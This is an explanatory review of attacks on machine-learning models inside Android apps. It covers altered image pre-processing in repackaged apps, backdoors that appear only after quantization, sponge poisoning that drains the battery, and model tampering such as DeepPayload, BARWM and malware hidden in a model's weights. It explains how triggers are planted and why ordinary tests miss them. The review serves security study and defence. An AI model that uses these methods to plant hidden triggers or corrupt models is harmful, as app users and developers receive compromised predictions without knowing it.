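# Data poisoning and input manipulation against machine-learning components in Android apps

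## How an Android app prepares data for a machine-learning model

Many Android apps run a trained machine-learning model on the phone itself instead of sending data to a server. An on-device model might find faces in a camera picture, read the text on a receipt or recognise a spoken command. The quality of its answers depends on the training data, the model file and the ordinary app code that turns each new picture or recording into numbers. Attackers can interfere at any of these points. Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, while input manipulation changes what a trained model receives without altering the model itself.

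An app that detects faces through the phone's camera can start missing faces it used to find if a change to the app causes the camera frames to reach the model rotated by 90 degrees. The preview on the screen still looks normal, and the app doesn't crash or show an error message. A programming mistake can cause this, and so can someone who deliberately alters the app. In either case, inspecting the model would not reveal the fault, because the model file is unchanged and the fault lies in the few steps between the camera and the model.

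### From camera frame to answer

*ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021), a paper about finding faults in models after developers move them from servers to phones, lists the routine steps in an Android app that classifies images: the app captures an image, converts its colours, resizes it, converts its values to the right kind of number, runs the model and reads the scores. The list should also include rotating the image.

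Phone cameras commonly deliver frames in a YUV format, which stores brightness separately from colour. Most image models take red, green and blue values, so the app converts the frame first. It also has to put the three colours in the order the model requires. MobileNet, a family of small image classifiers for phones, takes red first, while the older classifier VGG takes blue first.

The app then shrinks the picture. Google's sample MobileNetV2 model takes exactly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and a camera frame is usually much larger. The app can average all the pixels that fall into each new pixel, or it can use bilinear resampling, which blends only a few neighbouring pixels and skips the rest. Skipping pixels can produce jagged false patterns, though the two results look nearly alike to a person.

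Rotation is needed because the camera sensor sits at a fixed angle inside the phone, often a quarter turn away from the upright screen. The raw frame of a standing person then lies on its side. Google's *Detect faces with ML Kit on Android*, a guide for app developers, gives the correction for apps whose camera library does not supply it. With s for the angle of the sensor and d for the current rotation of the phone, both in degrees, the app computes

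r = (s − d + 360) mod 360 for the back camera, and

r = (s + d) mod 360 for the front camera.

A developer can easily use the front-camera formula for the back camera by mistake. If s is 90, both formulas give 90 when the phone is upright (d = 0), so the picture is the right way up. When the phone is held sideways (d = 90), the correct value is 0 but the front-camera formula gives 180, so the picture arrives upside down.

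The app's last step before running the model is to rescale the image's colour values. A camera stores each value v as a whole number from 0 to 255, but models mostly work on fractions. For models that take values from −1 to 1, the app calculates v/127.5 − 1. For those that take values from 0 to 1, it calculates v/255. If an app uses the second formula for a model that needs the first, the model receives black as 0 instead of −1, and 0 represented middle grey in its training. Qiu and colleagues compare the effect to a washed-out image and say that recognition still seems to work, but much less accurately.

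The whole chain fits into one line:

y = h(f(g(x)))

Here x is the raw input, g the pre-processing, f the model, h the post-processing and y the result on which the app acts. In the MobileNetV2 example, g turns a frame into 150,528 numbers, f turns those into 1,000 scores, one for each category of object, and h picks the highest score and looks up its name. The output of h can have important consequences. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for on-device models, gives the example of a skin-cancer app that takes a photograph and returns a melanoma prediction with a referral to a dermatologist.

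The model f receives only g(x), never x itself, so it cannot compare the two. The model file fixes the shape and number type of its input, and a mismatch can stop the program. But a frame with red and blue swapped has the same shape and type as a correct one, and so does a square frame turned on its side. The model can return an answer even when the input isn't a picture of anything. Google's introductory code for LiteRT, its runtime for on-device models, fills the whole input with zeros, runs the model, prints the highest-scoring category and reports that inference completed successfully. This is a reasonable way to check that the software runs, but it doesn't test whether the answer is meaningful.

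Mistakes in g also have an organisational cause. The people who train a model and the people who build it into an app often work on different teams, and the app developers have to write new code that reproduces the image processing used in training. Qiu and colleagues, who talked to engineers who ship such products, report that the developers have no easy way to check this code. Some conversions happen so deep inside the training software that the people who trained the model may not know about them and so cannot tell the app developers. Of the errors Qiu and colleagues tried on image classifiers, a 90-degree rotation did the most damage.

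### LiteRT and ML Kit

How much of g a developer has to write depends on which of Google's two main products the app uses.

LiteRT is the lower-level one. Until 2024 it was called TensorFlow Lite, and most of the research literature still uses that name. Wang, Parikh and colleagues (2026) confirm in *LiteRT*, Google's announcement of the current version, that it keeps the old file format, so existing models continue to run. A developer who uses LiteRT typically puts a model file into the app. The app's own code then loads the model, fills the input with correctly prepared numbers, starts the computation and interprets the scores. The developer is therefore responsible for all of g and all of h.

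ML Kit is a set of ready-made functions, including face detection. The developer never handles the numbers that enter the model. The app passes in a picture and gets back a list of faces with their positions, plus extras such as the probability that a person is smiling. According to Google's guide, the developer can build the face-detection model into the app, which adds about 6.9 MB, or have it downloaded separately through Google Play services, the background software through which Google supplies shared functions to apps. The second option adds only about 800 KB, but requests made before the download finishes produce no results.

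ML Kit splits the pre-processing g between the library and the app. The library evidently fits each picture to the model's input size, since it accepts pictures of many sizes. The app must describe the picture correctly in an input object, which Google's *InputImage* reference page documents. If the app starts from raw bytes, it must supply the image data, width, height, rotation and colour format. If it starts from an Android bitmap or a camera image, the dimensions come with the picture and the app adds only the rotation.

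The reference page lists one check on the rotation value: it must be 0, 90, 180 or 270, and any other number causes an error. The check cannot catch a 0 that should be 90, as in the opening case, because both values are allowed and the right one depends on how the photograph was taken. The output does not clearly reveal the mistake either, because a face detector returns an empty list both when it misses a face and when the photograph contains none.

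*Less Is More* (2026), a report on building a small language model into a mobile app, describes ML Kit's newer generative functions as a high-level way to use Gemini Nano, a Google language model that is part of the phone's system software. As of May 2026, only selected high-end phones supported it. The older functions still handle faces, text and objects in pictures, and the attacks on pre-processing concern these older functions.

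### How common on-device models are

The most recent count comes from AppBrain, a company that scans the apps on Google Play for known software components. According to its *Android Development Tool statistics and market share*, 1.12% of apps contained TensorFlow Lite code on 17 June 2026, and these apps accounted for 13.09% of installs. In October 2025, the figures in AppBrain's *Machine learning SDKs* were 0.95% and 11.19%. Few apps contain TensorFlow Lite, but those that do have more installs on average than other apps.

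These numbers show that the code is present in an app, not that the app uses it. AppBrain also describes its data as crowd-sourced, with complete coverage only for popular apps. The true share of apps with on-device functions is probably higher, because an app that leaves its ML Kit model to Google Play services may contain little for such a scan to find. In *High-performance ML & GenAI deployment on edge platforms*, Google claims a much larger figure for LiteRT, more than 100,000 applications. That page gives no date or method, and LiteRT also runs on iPhones, computers and web browsers, so the two counts do not measure the same thing.

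AI components in Android apps most often process images. Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAID*, searched 3,819 apps for AI-related components and assigned 54.80% of those they found to computer vision. They chose apps whose store descriptions suggested AI, so the study indicates what such apps use AI for, not how common AI is across the store.

### What an app package reveals and what its signature proves

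An Android app is distributed as a single compressed archive called an app package, or APK. Liu and colleagues list its usual contents as compiled program code, machine-code libraries, a manifest that declares the app's components, and folders of images, text and other material. The model is normally stored in one of these folders. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) gives the assets folder or the raw resources as the typical place, and adds that many developers use the same freely available models, so one model can appear in several apps.

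Anyone who installs an app has a copy of this archive, and the phone must be able to read it to run the app. Encryption can make reading harder, but the app has to include or fetch the means of decryption. Compiled Android code also keeps much of the original program's structure, and widely available software translates it back into code a programmer can follow. Anyone with a readable copy can also edit it, since nothing in the archive format prevents this.

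To protect the package against alteration, the developer, or Google Play on the developer's behalf, signs it with a secret key, and the phone verifies the signature at installation. A valid signature proves that the signer held that key and that nobody has changed the package since it was signed. It does not prove that the code is harmless. It also does not prove who the signer is, because Android accepts certificates that developers issue to themselves.

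Signing protects updates well, because Android accepts a new version only if it is signed with the same key or with a successor that the old key has authorised. An altered copy therefore cannot be installed as an update to the genuine app. On a first installation, however, Android has no earlier key to compare. An attacker can therefore alter a published app, sign it with a new key and distribute the copy, which is called repackaging. *Beyond the Model* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a study of altered pre-processing in ML Kit apps, assumes that the attacker takes an app from the official market and offers the changed copy in third-party markets. According to the paper, most of these markets seldom check what they distribute. A user who installs apps only from Google Play is much less exposed to this attack.

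Developers can obfuscate the code to make it harder to understand. Obfuscation commonly replaces the meaningful names of classes, methods and variables with short meaningless ones, and stronger forms also encrypt the text inside the program. The logic has to stay intact or the app would stop working. Sang and colleagues point out that renaming also leaves fixed values in place, along with the names of Android's own functions, which the app must call by their real names. Obfuscation therefore slows an attacker down, but the code that handles images remains in the package, and an attacker can still recognise it by what it does.

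How widely developers use obfuscation is hard to determine. Sang and colleagues cite earlier work that found it in about half of apps with more than 10 million downloads. In the AI apps that Liu and colleagues examined, the median share of obfuscated file names was only 11.94%. But those apps came from an earlier search for telltale keywords in decompiled apps. Such a search tends to miss the apps that hide their names best, so the real share could well be higher.

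### Why the model on the phone does not learn

The model in the package is usually inference-only, which means that it makes predictions and does not change as a result. To train a model, the software needs the correct answers, and it must work out how each weight (one of the model's internal numbers) contributed to an error and adjust the weights over many rounds. Phones have little memory and computing power to spare for this, so developers train the model on larger machines and then convert it for the phone. Qiu and colleagues describe how this conversion removes the operations that only training requires and merges others to save time.

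Conversion often includes quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. In the simplest version, the software computes 255 · (w − min)/(max − min) for each weight w, where min and max are the limits of the range, and drops the fraction to get a whole number from 0 to 255. The lost precision cannot be recovered. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on protecting on-device models against theft, states that nobody can modify a converted model and turn it back into the original TensorFlow model. This does not imply protection against tampering, since the survey by Huang and colleagues includes attacks that change the model's weights on the device.

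Some models can also be trained on the device. Sang and colleagues count local re-training, which adapts a model to its user's habits, among the advantages of on-device models, and Huang and colleagues treat on-device training as an emerging field whose security still needs research. The usual model only runs inference, though, so a sideways frame makes the result for that frame wrong but doesn't change the weights, and the model works as well as before once the frames are upright again.

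## Data poisoning, input manipulation and model tampering

When an attack causes a face-detection app to miss faces, the attacker may have corrupted the pictures from which the model learned, the pictures it now receives, or the model itself. The formula y = h(f(g(x))) covers only what happens on the phone, so the definitions need one more line for what happened earlier:

f = T(D)

Here D is the training data and T is the training procedure that turns it into the model f. In data poisoning, the attacker changes D, so the developer's own training produces a faulty model. In input manipulation, the attacker leaves f unchanged and alters either the raw input x, for example with a false camera feed, or the pre-processing g. In model tampering, the attacker changes f after training has ended. These definitions exclude changes to the post-processing h, such as swapping two category names in an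 edited app, because they are ordinary software tampering and affect neither the model nor its input.

A developer who suspects an attack can partly distinguish data poisoning, input manipulation and model tampering by comparing the model file on an affected phone with the file the company released. If the files differ, someone has tampered with the model. If they match, the developer can run the model on correctly prepared pictures. Wrong answers point to the training. Correct answers point to the input path, but they don't rule out poisoning, because a poisoned model can do well on every ordinary picture and fail only on pictures that contain a particular mark.

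### Why altered pre-processing is not data poisoning

Sang and colleagues altered how ML Kit apps prepare images and call their method a data processing-based attack. It can be confused with data poisoning because the names are similar and both attacks give a model bad data. A poisoned model, however, stays faulty even when the app prepares its input correctly. The models in the ML Kit apps only ran inference, so the harm ends when someone restores the original image preparation step.

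Surveys of the field use categories other than data poisoning, input manipulation and model tampering. Huang and colleagues sort attackers by whether they act on the input, the stored model or the running program. They class pre-processing manipulation as an adversarial attack, alongside pictures with tiny calculated changes that mislead a model, and assign it to an attacker who acts on the input. This fits only in part, because the attacker leaves the model unchanged but has to do much more than supply a picture, editing the app's code and persuading people to install the altered copy. The survey also lists tampering with pre-processing routines as a breach of integrity, its term for protection against unauthorised changes. The two labels are compatible, since one describes where the attack acts and the other what it violates, and neither makes the attack data poisoning.

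The survey's scheme has no attacker who acts during training, so it describes attacks that begin in training, including the two in the next part, as combinations of attacks on the input and on the stored model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works published between 2019 and 2025 and excludes research on training. Both surveys are reasonable guides to what can go wrong on the phone, but a developer who relied on them alone could overlook any problems introduced before the model was installed.

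### How poisoning reaches an app that does not learn

Most on-device models never learn on the phone, so poisoning has to reach them earlier. A developer may pay another company to train the model, download a finished one from a public collection, or train on data gathered from the internet. In each case someone else has a chance to interfere. The developer then puts the poisoned model into the app and signs the package. The signature is valid and the app is genuine, so a user who installs only from Google Play gets the poisoned model too. (Poisoning the classifiers that detect Android malware is a different matter, because those classifiers judge apps from outside and are not components of them.)

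The best-known use of poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choice whenever the input contains a certain trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to a few training pictures and relabels them. Training then minimises

L = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ ℓ(f(x*), y*)

where ℓ measures the error on one picture, the first sum runs over clean pictures x with their true labels y, and the second over pictures x* that contain the trigger and carry the false label y*. The model gets good at both tasks. Its accuracy on clean pictures hardly changes, which is why an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

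An attacker can use the conversion of models for phones to hide a backdoor even from tests designed to find one. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) built models that behaved correctly at full precision, with or without the trigger, but acquired a working backdoor when TensorFlow Lite quantized them. The method relies on rounding. If quantization turns both 10.8 and 11.2 into 11, two models with different full-precision weights can become identical. Ma and colleagues first trained a model with an ordinary backdoor, using a small white square in the corner of the picture as the trigger and poisoning 1% of the training data. They then trained it further on pictures that had the square but the correct label, so that it stopped reacting to the square, while keeping each weight within the range that rounded to the same value as before.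 Quantizing the model therefore restored the backdoor.

The tests used three kinds of image classifier on three standard datasets: handwritten digits, small photographs of objects, and German traffic signs. At full precision, the attacked models gave the attacker's answer for at most 1.04% of pictures with the trigger, which is about the rate of ordinary mistakes. After conversion to 8-bit numbers, the rate was between 98.79% and 100%. On the small photographs, the attacked ResNet18 classifier was 93.93% accurate before conversion and 93.47% after it, compared with 93.44% and 93.39% for a clean ResNet18.

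Ma and colleagues recommend that developers test the quantized model for backdoors, but they explain that few would do so. Detection methods are generally designed for full-precision models, and quantized models run very slowly on desktop computers, at about six seconds per picture on the researchers' machine. Of the four detection methods they tried, Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in only some of the quantized models, and two others missed it. They reported the attack to Google's TensorFlow Lite team, which confirmed that no change to its software would prevent it, because the weakness comes from quantizing after training in general. The researchers found, however, that adding random noise to the full-precision weights before quantization removes the backdoor.

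The attacker has to control the whole training process and know how the developer will convert the model. A company that sells training services, or someone who publishes free models, could meet both conditions. Someone who can only slip pictures into a data set could carry out the first stage but not the second. The experiments show that the conversion can hide a backdoor, but they do not measure how often this happens in published apps, because they used standard research data sets.

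### Poisoning that drains the battery

*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) introduced sponge poisoning, which makes a model use more energy on every input while its answers stay about as good as before. Many models pass their intermediate values through the function max(0, v), which turns negative values into zero, and some chips save work by skipping multiplications by zero. One Samsung phone processor, for example, handles 2.1 trillion operations per second when none of a model's weights are zero and 6.9 trillion when 75% are. A poisoned model produces fewer zeros, so it loses some of this advantage.

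Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, tested the idea on phones. Their training procedure looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ_D ℓ(x, y, w) − λ Σ_P E(x, w)

The first sum is the usual error over the training data D. E estimates how many intermediate values are not zero, P is the part of the data the attacker controls, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to wasting energy. The minus sign makes training favor nonzero values.

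This stretches the word poisoning, because the attacker changes how the training program adjusts the weights when it reaches the pictures in P, but leaves the pictures and their labels as they are. In terms of f = T(D), the attacker has changed T. Wang and colleagues therefore assume a developer who hands the training to an outside company and afterwards checks only the accuracy of the result. An attacker who could only add pictures to the data set could not use this method.

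The researchers trained two small classifiers, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, on 50,000 small photographs, a quarter of which the attacker controlled. An Android app then ran each model continuously, starting from a full battery, in flight mode and at minimum screen brightness. One phone had a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, Qualcomm's latest processor at the time, and the other had an older Snapdragon 845 with less advanced machine-learning hardware. The table compares clean models with sponge-poisoned ones. For MobileNetV3, it shows the strongest of three λ settings. The running times exclude the first ten rounds, which the researchers recorded separately.

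| Processor | Model | Battery used, clean | Battery used, poisoned | Time, clean | Time, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV3 | 16% | 21% | 37.2 min | 33.9 min |
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 | MobileNetV2 | 16% | 20% | 27.0 min | 27.1 min |
| Snapdragon 845 | MobileNetV3 | 16% | 18% | 24.0 min | 23.6 min |
| Snapdragon 845 | MobileNetV2 | 14% | 16% | 19.3 min | 20.1 min |

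On the newer processor, the poisoned models used a quarter to a third more of the battery. On the older one, the difference was two percentage points, from which Wang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. They suggest that the attack has little effect on a chip that skips few computations to begin with. If so, phones with better machine-learning hardware are more exposed to the attack.

The measurements hardly support the paper's further claim that the attack slows the model down. Two of the four poisoned models finished sooner than their clean counterparts, and a third took practically the same time. Running time may also be a poor measure here, because the newer processor was slower than the older one throughout, probably because the phone throttles it when it overheats. The energy figures are not entirely consistent either. For MobileNetV2 on the newer phone, the battery display showed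 clearly higher consumption, while the app's own readings of current and voltage gave slightly lower power. The attack preserves accuracy only within limits, since MobileNetV2 became steadily less accurate as the researchers raised λ. The experiment makes higher battery drain on a modern phone plausible, but a test of non-stop inference on two phones is weak evidence of what a user would notice.

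### Changing the finished model

In model tampering, the attacker extracts the model from a published app, changes it and puts it back. This requires no access to the developer's training process, but the attacker must still get the altered app to users, as with any repackaged app. The three main tampering attacks differ in what they alter.

Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, attached a second, very small model to the original without changing the original's weights. The small model detects a trigger in the picture and then replaces the output with the attacker's answer. The trigger can be an ordinary object, such as a warning symbol on a phone screen or a handwritten sign. In photographs from 30 volunteers, the detector correctly judged whether the trigger was present in 93.5% of cases for the warning symbol, 81.0% for a face mask and 78.5% for the handwritten sign. Adding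 the detector slowed five well-known classifiers by less than two milliseconds per picture and lowered their accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, because it sometimes detected a trigger that wasn't there.

Li and colleagues then collected 43,507 apps from Google Play, found 116 that contained a suitable model file, and ran the attack on them automatically. It succeeded in 54 (46.6%), including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. They counted an attack as successful if the altered app still ran normally without crashing. They demonstrated the actual effect in a few cases, such as a traffic-sign app that read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a no-stopping sign. The figure of 54 is therefore better evidence of how many apps accept a replaced model than of how reliably an attacker could control them.

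Of the 62 failures, 34 came from apps that resisted repackaging, for instance by checking their own signature and shutting down if it was wrong. The other 28 involved file formats or input types that the researchers' software did not support, a limitation they expect an attacker could overcome. So the only real protection they found was a check on the app as a whole. When they submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs, none of the programs flagged them.

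DeepPayload adds an extra branch to the model, which anyone who inspects the model's structure can see. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* presents BARWM, a method that changes the model's weights but not its structure. A model converted for use in an app cannot be trained, so the attacker first builds an equivalent copy that can be. The attacker then collects pictures that fit the model's categories, poisons them, retrains the copy and converts it back to the app's format. The trigger is a faint pattern that another neural network computes separately for each picture, so there is no single pattern to search for. The researchers collected 38,387 apps, extracted 89 models and attacked those whose function they could work out. BARWM succeeded 12.50% more often on average than DeepPayload.

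In a comparison on four standard models, BARWM's developers also reported accuracy on clean pictures 15.69% higher than DeepPayload's. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that DeepPayload reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Because the developers were evaluating a competing method and the two papers ran different tests, the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. BARWM also has the practical drawback that someone has to add its computed pattern to a picture before the model receives it, whereas DeepPayload reacts to an object that anyone can hold in front of the camera.

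BARWM counts as model tampering even though it uses poisoned data. The attacker poisons a private dataset only to retrain a stolen copy of the model and get new weights for it. The developer's data and model remain clean.

TYPHON (2026) requires no training. According to Huang and colleagues, it builds a copy of the model whose weights can be overwritten and computes the harmful values directly. It can make the model generally worse or give it a backdoor, while keeping answers to ordinary inputs usable. Finding which weights to change is difficult because a model has many of them and they depend on one another. The survey calls TYPHON the first practical attack of its kind but gives no success rate. This assessment is not independent, because Huang is first author of both the survey and the TYPHON paper.

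Some attackers alter a model without any interest in its predictions. *MalModel* hides malware in a model's weights. Once the app runs the malware, it can read text messages or take screenshots. In the best case, the model lost only 0.35% of its accuracy, and the attack worked on 41% of the tested apps with on-device models. This is model tampering because f changes after training, but testing the model's predictions would be the wrong way to look for the problem, since the model only serves as a hiding place.

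### Borderline cases

The definitions work well when a single developer trains a model once and ships it, but they are harder to apply when many apps share a model or training continues after release.

Android apps often share models. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) found 267 TensorFlow Lite models among 62,822 apps, and 79.78% of these models had exactly the same weights as at least one other. Most of the duplicates, 182 models, came from Google's Mobile Vision framework. Of the remaining 85 models in the sample, 61.18% closely resembled the structure of a free model in Google's public TensorFlow Hub collection, and about half shared a substantial part of their weights with one. Developers evidently adjust public models to their own tasks, a practice called fine-tuning. The study did not look for poisoned models, but the reuse it found shows how widely one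 could spread.

If an attacker corrupts the data used to train a public model, every app that uses the model suffers from data poisoning, even if the app developers' own data is clean. If the attacker instead replaces the finished model file in the collection, the attack is model tampering. App developers cannot tell these attacks apart, because the file they download is the only version they know. Comparing the phone's copy with the released one would not help, because the two would match. Fine-tuning may remove a backdoor by accident, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which retraining prevented 94.1% of backdoor attacks. That result does not guarantee protection for an app whose developer adjusts only the last part of the model and leaves the rest unchanged.

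An app that fine-tunes its model on the user's photographs uses the same pictures as input and as training data. Altering the app so that it turns every photograph on its side is pre-processing manipulation. If the app also trains on the sideways pictures, the alteration is also data poisoning, and the model may still perform worse after someone corrects the rotation. If the app learns from everything in the photo gallery, an attacker might be able to poison the model without altering the app, by sending the user a few misleading pictures through a messenger.

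It is unknown how well any of this would work on a phone. Google already offers on-device training for LiteRT, but Huang and colleagues report that research has dealt only with models that do not change after release, and they call the security of on-device training "unexplored". They expect new risks because training exposes the user's data and the changes to the weights. Their example is a fashion app that adapts to its user's taste, but they cite no experiment on poisoning such an app. An attack on one user's photographs would affect only that user's copy of the model.

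This limit does not apply to a keyboard that improves its word suggestions through federated learning. Tsiatsikas and colleagues explain that each device trains the model on its own data and sends the new weights to a server, which combines them into a common model and returns it to all the devices. The typed text never leaves the phone, so the operator cannot inspect it for poison. An attacker with a number of phones could type misleading text into them. This is data poisoning in the strict sense, since the phones correctly compute their updates from bad data. The attacker could instead send the server forged weights. In that case no training data is corrupt, and the finished model f is intact until the server combines the updates, so this attack fits none of the three definitions exactly. It is closest to sponge poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the training procedure T.

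Either way, other people's phones receive the corrupted model as a genuine update from the operator. If the server takes a plain average of 1,000 updates, each one counts for a thousandth of the result, so an attacker needs many phones or an unusually large forged update. The operator can limit the size of the updates it accepts. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* concludes that controlling a few updates can be enough to raise a model's energy use, and names federated learning as one setting where this could happen. Its experiments used image classifiers, so they don't establish how many phones an attacker would need to corrupt a keyboard's suggestions.

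## What errors in pre-processing do to accuracy

A model's weights suit only the kind of input it was trained on. If a model f was trained with pre-processing g but the app uses a different version g′, the phone computes f(g′(x)) instead of f(g(x)). The loss of accuracy depends on how unusual g′(x) is compared with the training data. Slightly darkening a photograph does little harm because the training pictures already varied in brightness, but turning it on its side can do much more because few training pictures looked like that.

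### Rotation, resizing and colour order

Many image classifiers for phones are convolutional networks. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and records how well each spot matches each filter. Because it applies the same filters everywhere, the network can recognise a cat on the left of the picture about as well as one on the right. It has no such mechanism for rotation. If the picture is rotated by a quarter turn, horizontal edges become vertical, and a filter that responds to horizontal edges hardly responds to them. A later layer that detects two eyes above a mouth now receives the eyes beside the mouth.

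Training on many sideways pictures would help, but people photograph most things upright. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) call this "photographer's bias" and think it partly explains the failures of two widely used vision models. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, misclassifies objects photographed from uncommon angles. SAM, which traces the outlines of objects, makes mistakes when an object lies on its side.

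Resizing can change a picture's fine texture, proportions or amount of detail. The effect on texture depends on the resizing method, which varies between software libraries even when their functions have similar names. When shrinking a picture, some libraries average over a wider area, while another blurs the picture first. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) compared common libraries on 50 photographs and found that the results depend on the library. It did not measure accuracy and does not claim that classifiers are unusually sensitive to these differences.

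An app distorts the objects in a rectangular frame when it resizes the frame directly to a square. Resizing from 640 by 480 pixels to 224 by 224, for example, shrinks the width to 35% and the height to 47%, so a ball becomes an upright oval. Letterboxing avoids this by shrinking both sides by the same factor and filling the remaining space with a plain border.

The distortion is especially harmful when the app has to measure something. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested models that measure the heads of unborn babies in ultrasound pictures from a cheap handheld probe. The average error was 49.45 mm with direct resizing and 16.59 mm with letterboxing, for the same pictures and models. Direct resizing made every measurement too small, because an ellipse fitted to a squashed head has a shorter outline. It also made the results of the five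 trained models vary more, with a standard deviation of 12.03 mm instead of 0.57 mm. Even with the best pre-processing, a 6.9-fold gap remained between the handheld probe and the hospital equipment.

If the app swaps the red and blue channels, a red pixel with the values (200, 50, 30) becomes (30, 50, 200), which is blue. Grey pixels stay the same because their three values are equal, and the outlines of objects mostly survive. A model that recognises chairs by their shape may therefore lose little accuracy, while one that separates ripe tomatoes from unripe ones could become useless.

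### Value range: a worked example

Suppose a model needs pixel values between −1 and 1, but the app divides by 255 and so produces values between 0 and 1. Before the division, a dark pixel might have a value of 50 and a bright one next to it a value of 200.

| Pixel | Correct: v/127.5 − 1 | Wrong: v/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.608 | 0.196 |
| 200 | 0.569 | 0.784 |
| Gap between them | 1.18 | 0.59 |

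The gap is half as large as it should be, and both values have moved upward. In general, the mistake turns each correct value u into

u′ = (u + 1)/2

The wrong values give the model the same input as a correctly prepared photo of a much paler scene. A value of 0.196 on the scale from −1 to 1 stands for a brightness of 127.5 · (0.196 + 1), or about 152.5, and 0.784 stands for about 227.5.

Pre-processing errors can also make the model's first layer miss edges. For example, a filter might detect edges by subtracting the dark pixel from the bright one and then subtracting a threshold of 0.8. As in many networks, the layer then replaces negative results with zero. With the correct values, the filter gives 1.18 − 0.8 = 0.38, so the layer passes the edge on to the next one. With the wrong values, it gives 0.59 − 0.8 = −0.21, which becomes zero, and the edge is lost. A stronger edge would still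 get through, which is one reason the model may keep recognising some pictures but fail on others.

Even a range check would not catch the mistake, because every number between 0 and 1 also lies between −1 and 1.

### Measurements on Android apps

Qiu and colleagues measured how such mistakes affect accuracy. They ran image apps on two Google phones, the Pixel 3 and Pixel 4, and had them read test pictures from storage instead of the camera, so that the correct answers were known. They tested Inception v3, DenseNet 121, ResNet50 v2 and three versions of MobileNet on pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They first measured each model's accuracy with the same pre-processing as in its training, then introduced one fault at a time and counted how often the highest-scoring category was still correct.

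| Fault | What the researchers changed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | for example, bilinear resampling instead of averaging | 1–3% |
| Colour order | for example, blue first instead of red first | 7–19% |
| Value range | for example, 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1 | up to 20% |
| Rotation | turned the picture by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

The smallest accuracy loss from rotation was larger than the largest loss from any other fault, even though the developers of most of these models had added random rotations, flips or similar changes to the training pictures. Such rotations are often small tilts, which would do little to prepare a model for a quarter turn.

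The paper reports these losses with a percent sign but doesn't state whether they are percentage points or relative losses. If a model starts at 70% accuracy, a loss of 39 percentage points leaves 31%, while a relative loss of 39% leaves about 43%. The figures are more likely percentage points, because the researchers compare accuracies that are themselves percentages.

Pre-processing errors had less effect on other tasks. For two object detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, the wrong colour order or value range lowered mean average precision by up to 4%, and a different resizing method changed it by only 0.1%. Mean average precision reflects both whether a detector finds the objects and how accurately it places them. The errors also had less effect on a model that divides a picture into regions.

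To recognise speech, the app first converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. Scaling the spectrogram incorrectly made two models that recognise spoken commands significantly less accurate. By contrast, when Qiu and colleagues changed the text of film reviews to lower case, one language model's internal numbers changed drastically, but it judged whether the reviews were positive exactly as accurately as before.

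All of these faults were accidental, and the models were ones available in 2021. The researchers reproduced mistakes that engineers had described from real products, and they mention a large internet search company whose image apps performed much worse on phones than expected. They didn't look for the most harmful change, and the reported losses come from single faults rather than combinations. Someone altering an app on purpose could therefore reduce accuracy by more than these figures show.

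### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Most of the recent measurements concern vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. Some of these models have become much more tolerant of rotated images, but others have not. *Seeing Straight* (Goswami, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well software extracts information from 347 scanned receipts, comparing upright receipts with a mixture in which a quarter were upright and the rest were turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

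A quarter of the receipts in the mixture were still upright, so the average accuracy understates how much turning a receipt hurts accuracy. If u is the accuracy on upright receipts and m the accuracy on the mixture, the accuracy on turned receipts is roughly (4m − u)/3, assuming the upright quarter was as easy as the whole set. The last column shows this estimate.

| Software | All upright | Mixture | Turned receipts, estimated |
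|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | 64.5% | 15.6% | about 0% |
| Tesseract | 49.1% | 24.1% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.3% | 47.8% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 46.6% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.6% | 68.2% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.7% | 70% |

The first two are specialised text-recognition programs, and the others are vision-language models. docTR apparently extracted almost nothing from turned receipts. Gemini 2.5 Flash read them about as well as upright ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same company, lost about a third of its accuracy. A newer or larger model therefore doesn't necessarily handle rotation better. When the researchers turned the receipts upright with their own software, docTR recovered to 63.1%, which confirms that orientation had caused the loss.

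Gemini 2.5 Flash's tolerance of rotation also had limits. Its word error score rose from 35.0 to 53.7 on scanned forms turned in steps of 30 degrees, and from 35.0 to 66.4 on pages in 11 Indian languages. A mistake in a phone's rotation setting normally produces only quarter turns, so the receipts are the closer comparison for Android apps. Still, the results for Indian languages suggest that tolerance on English receipts may not carry over to other material.

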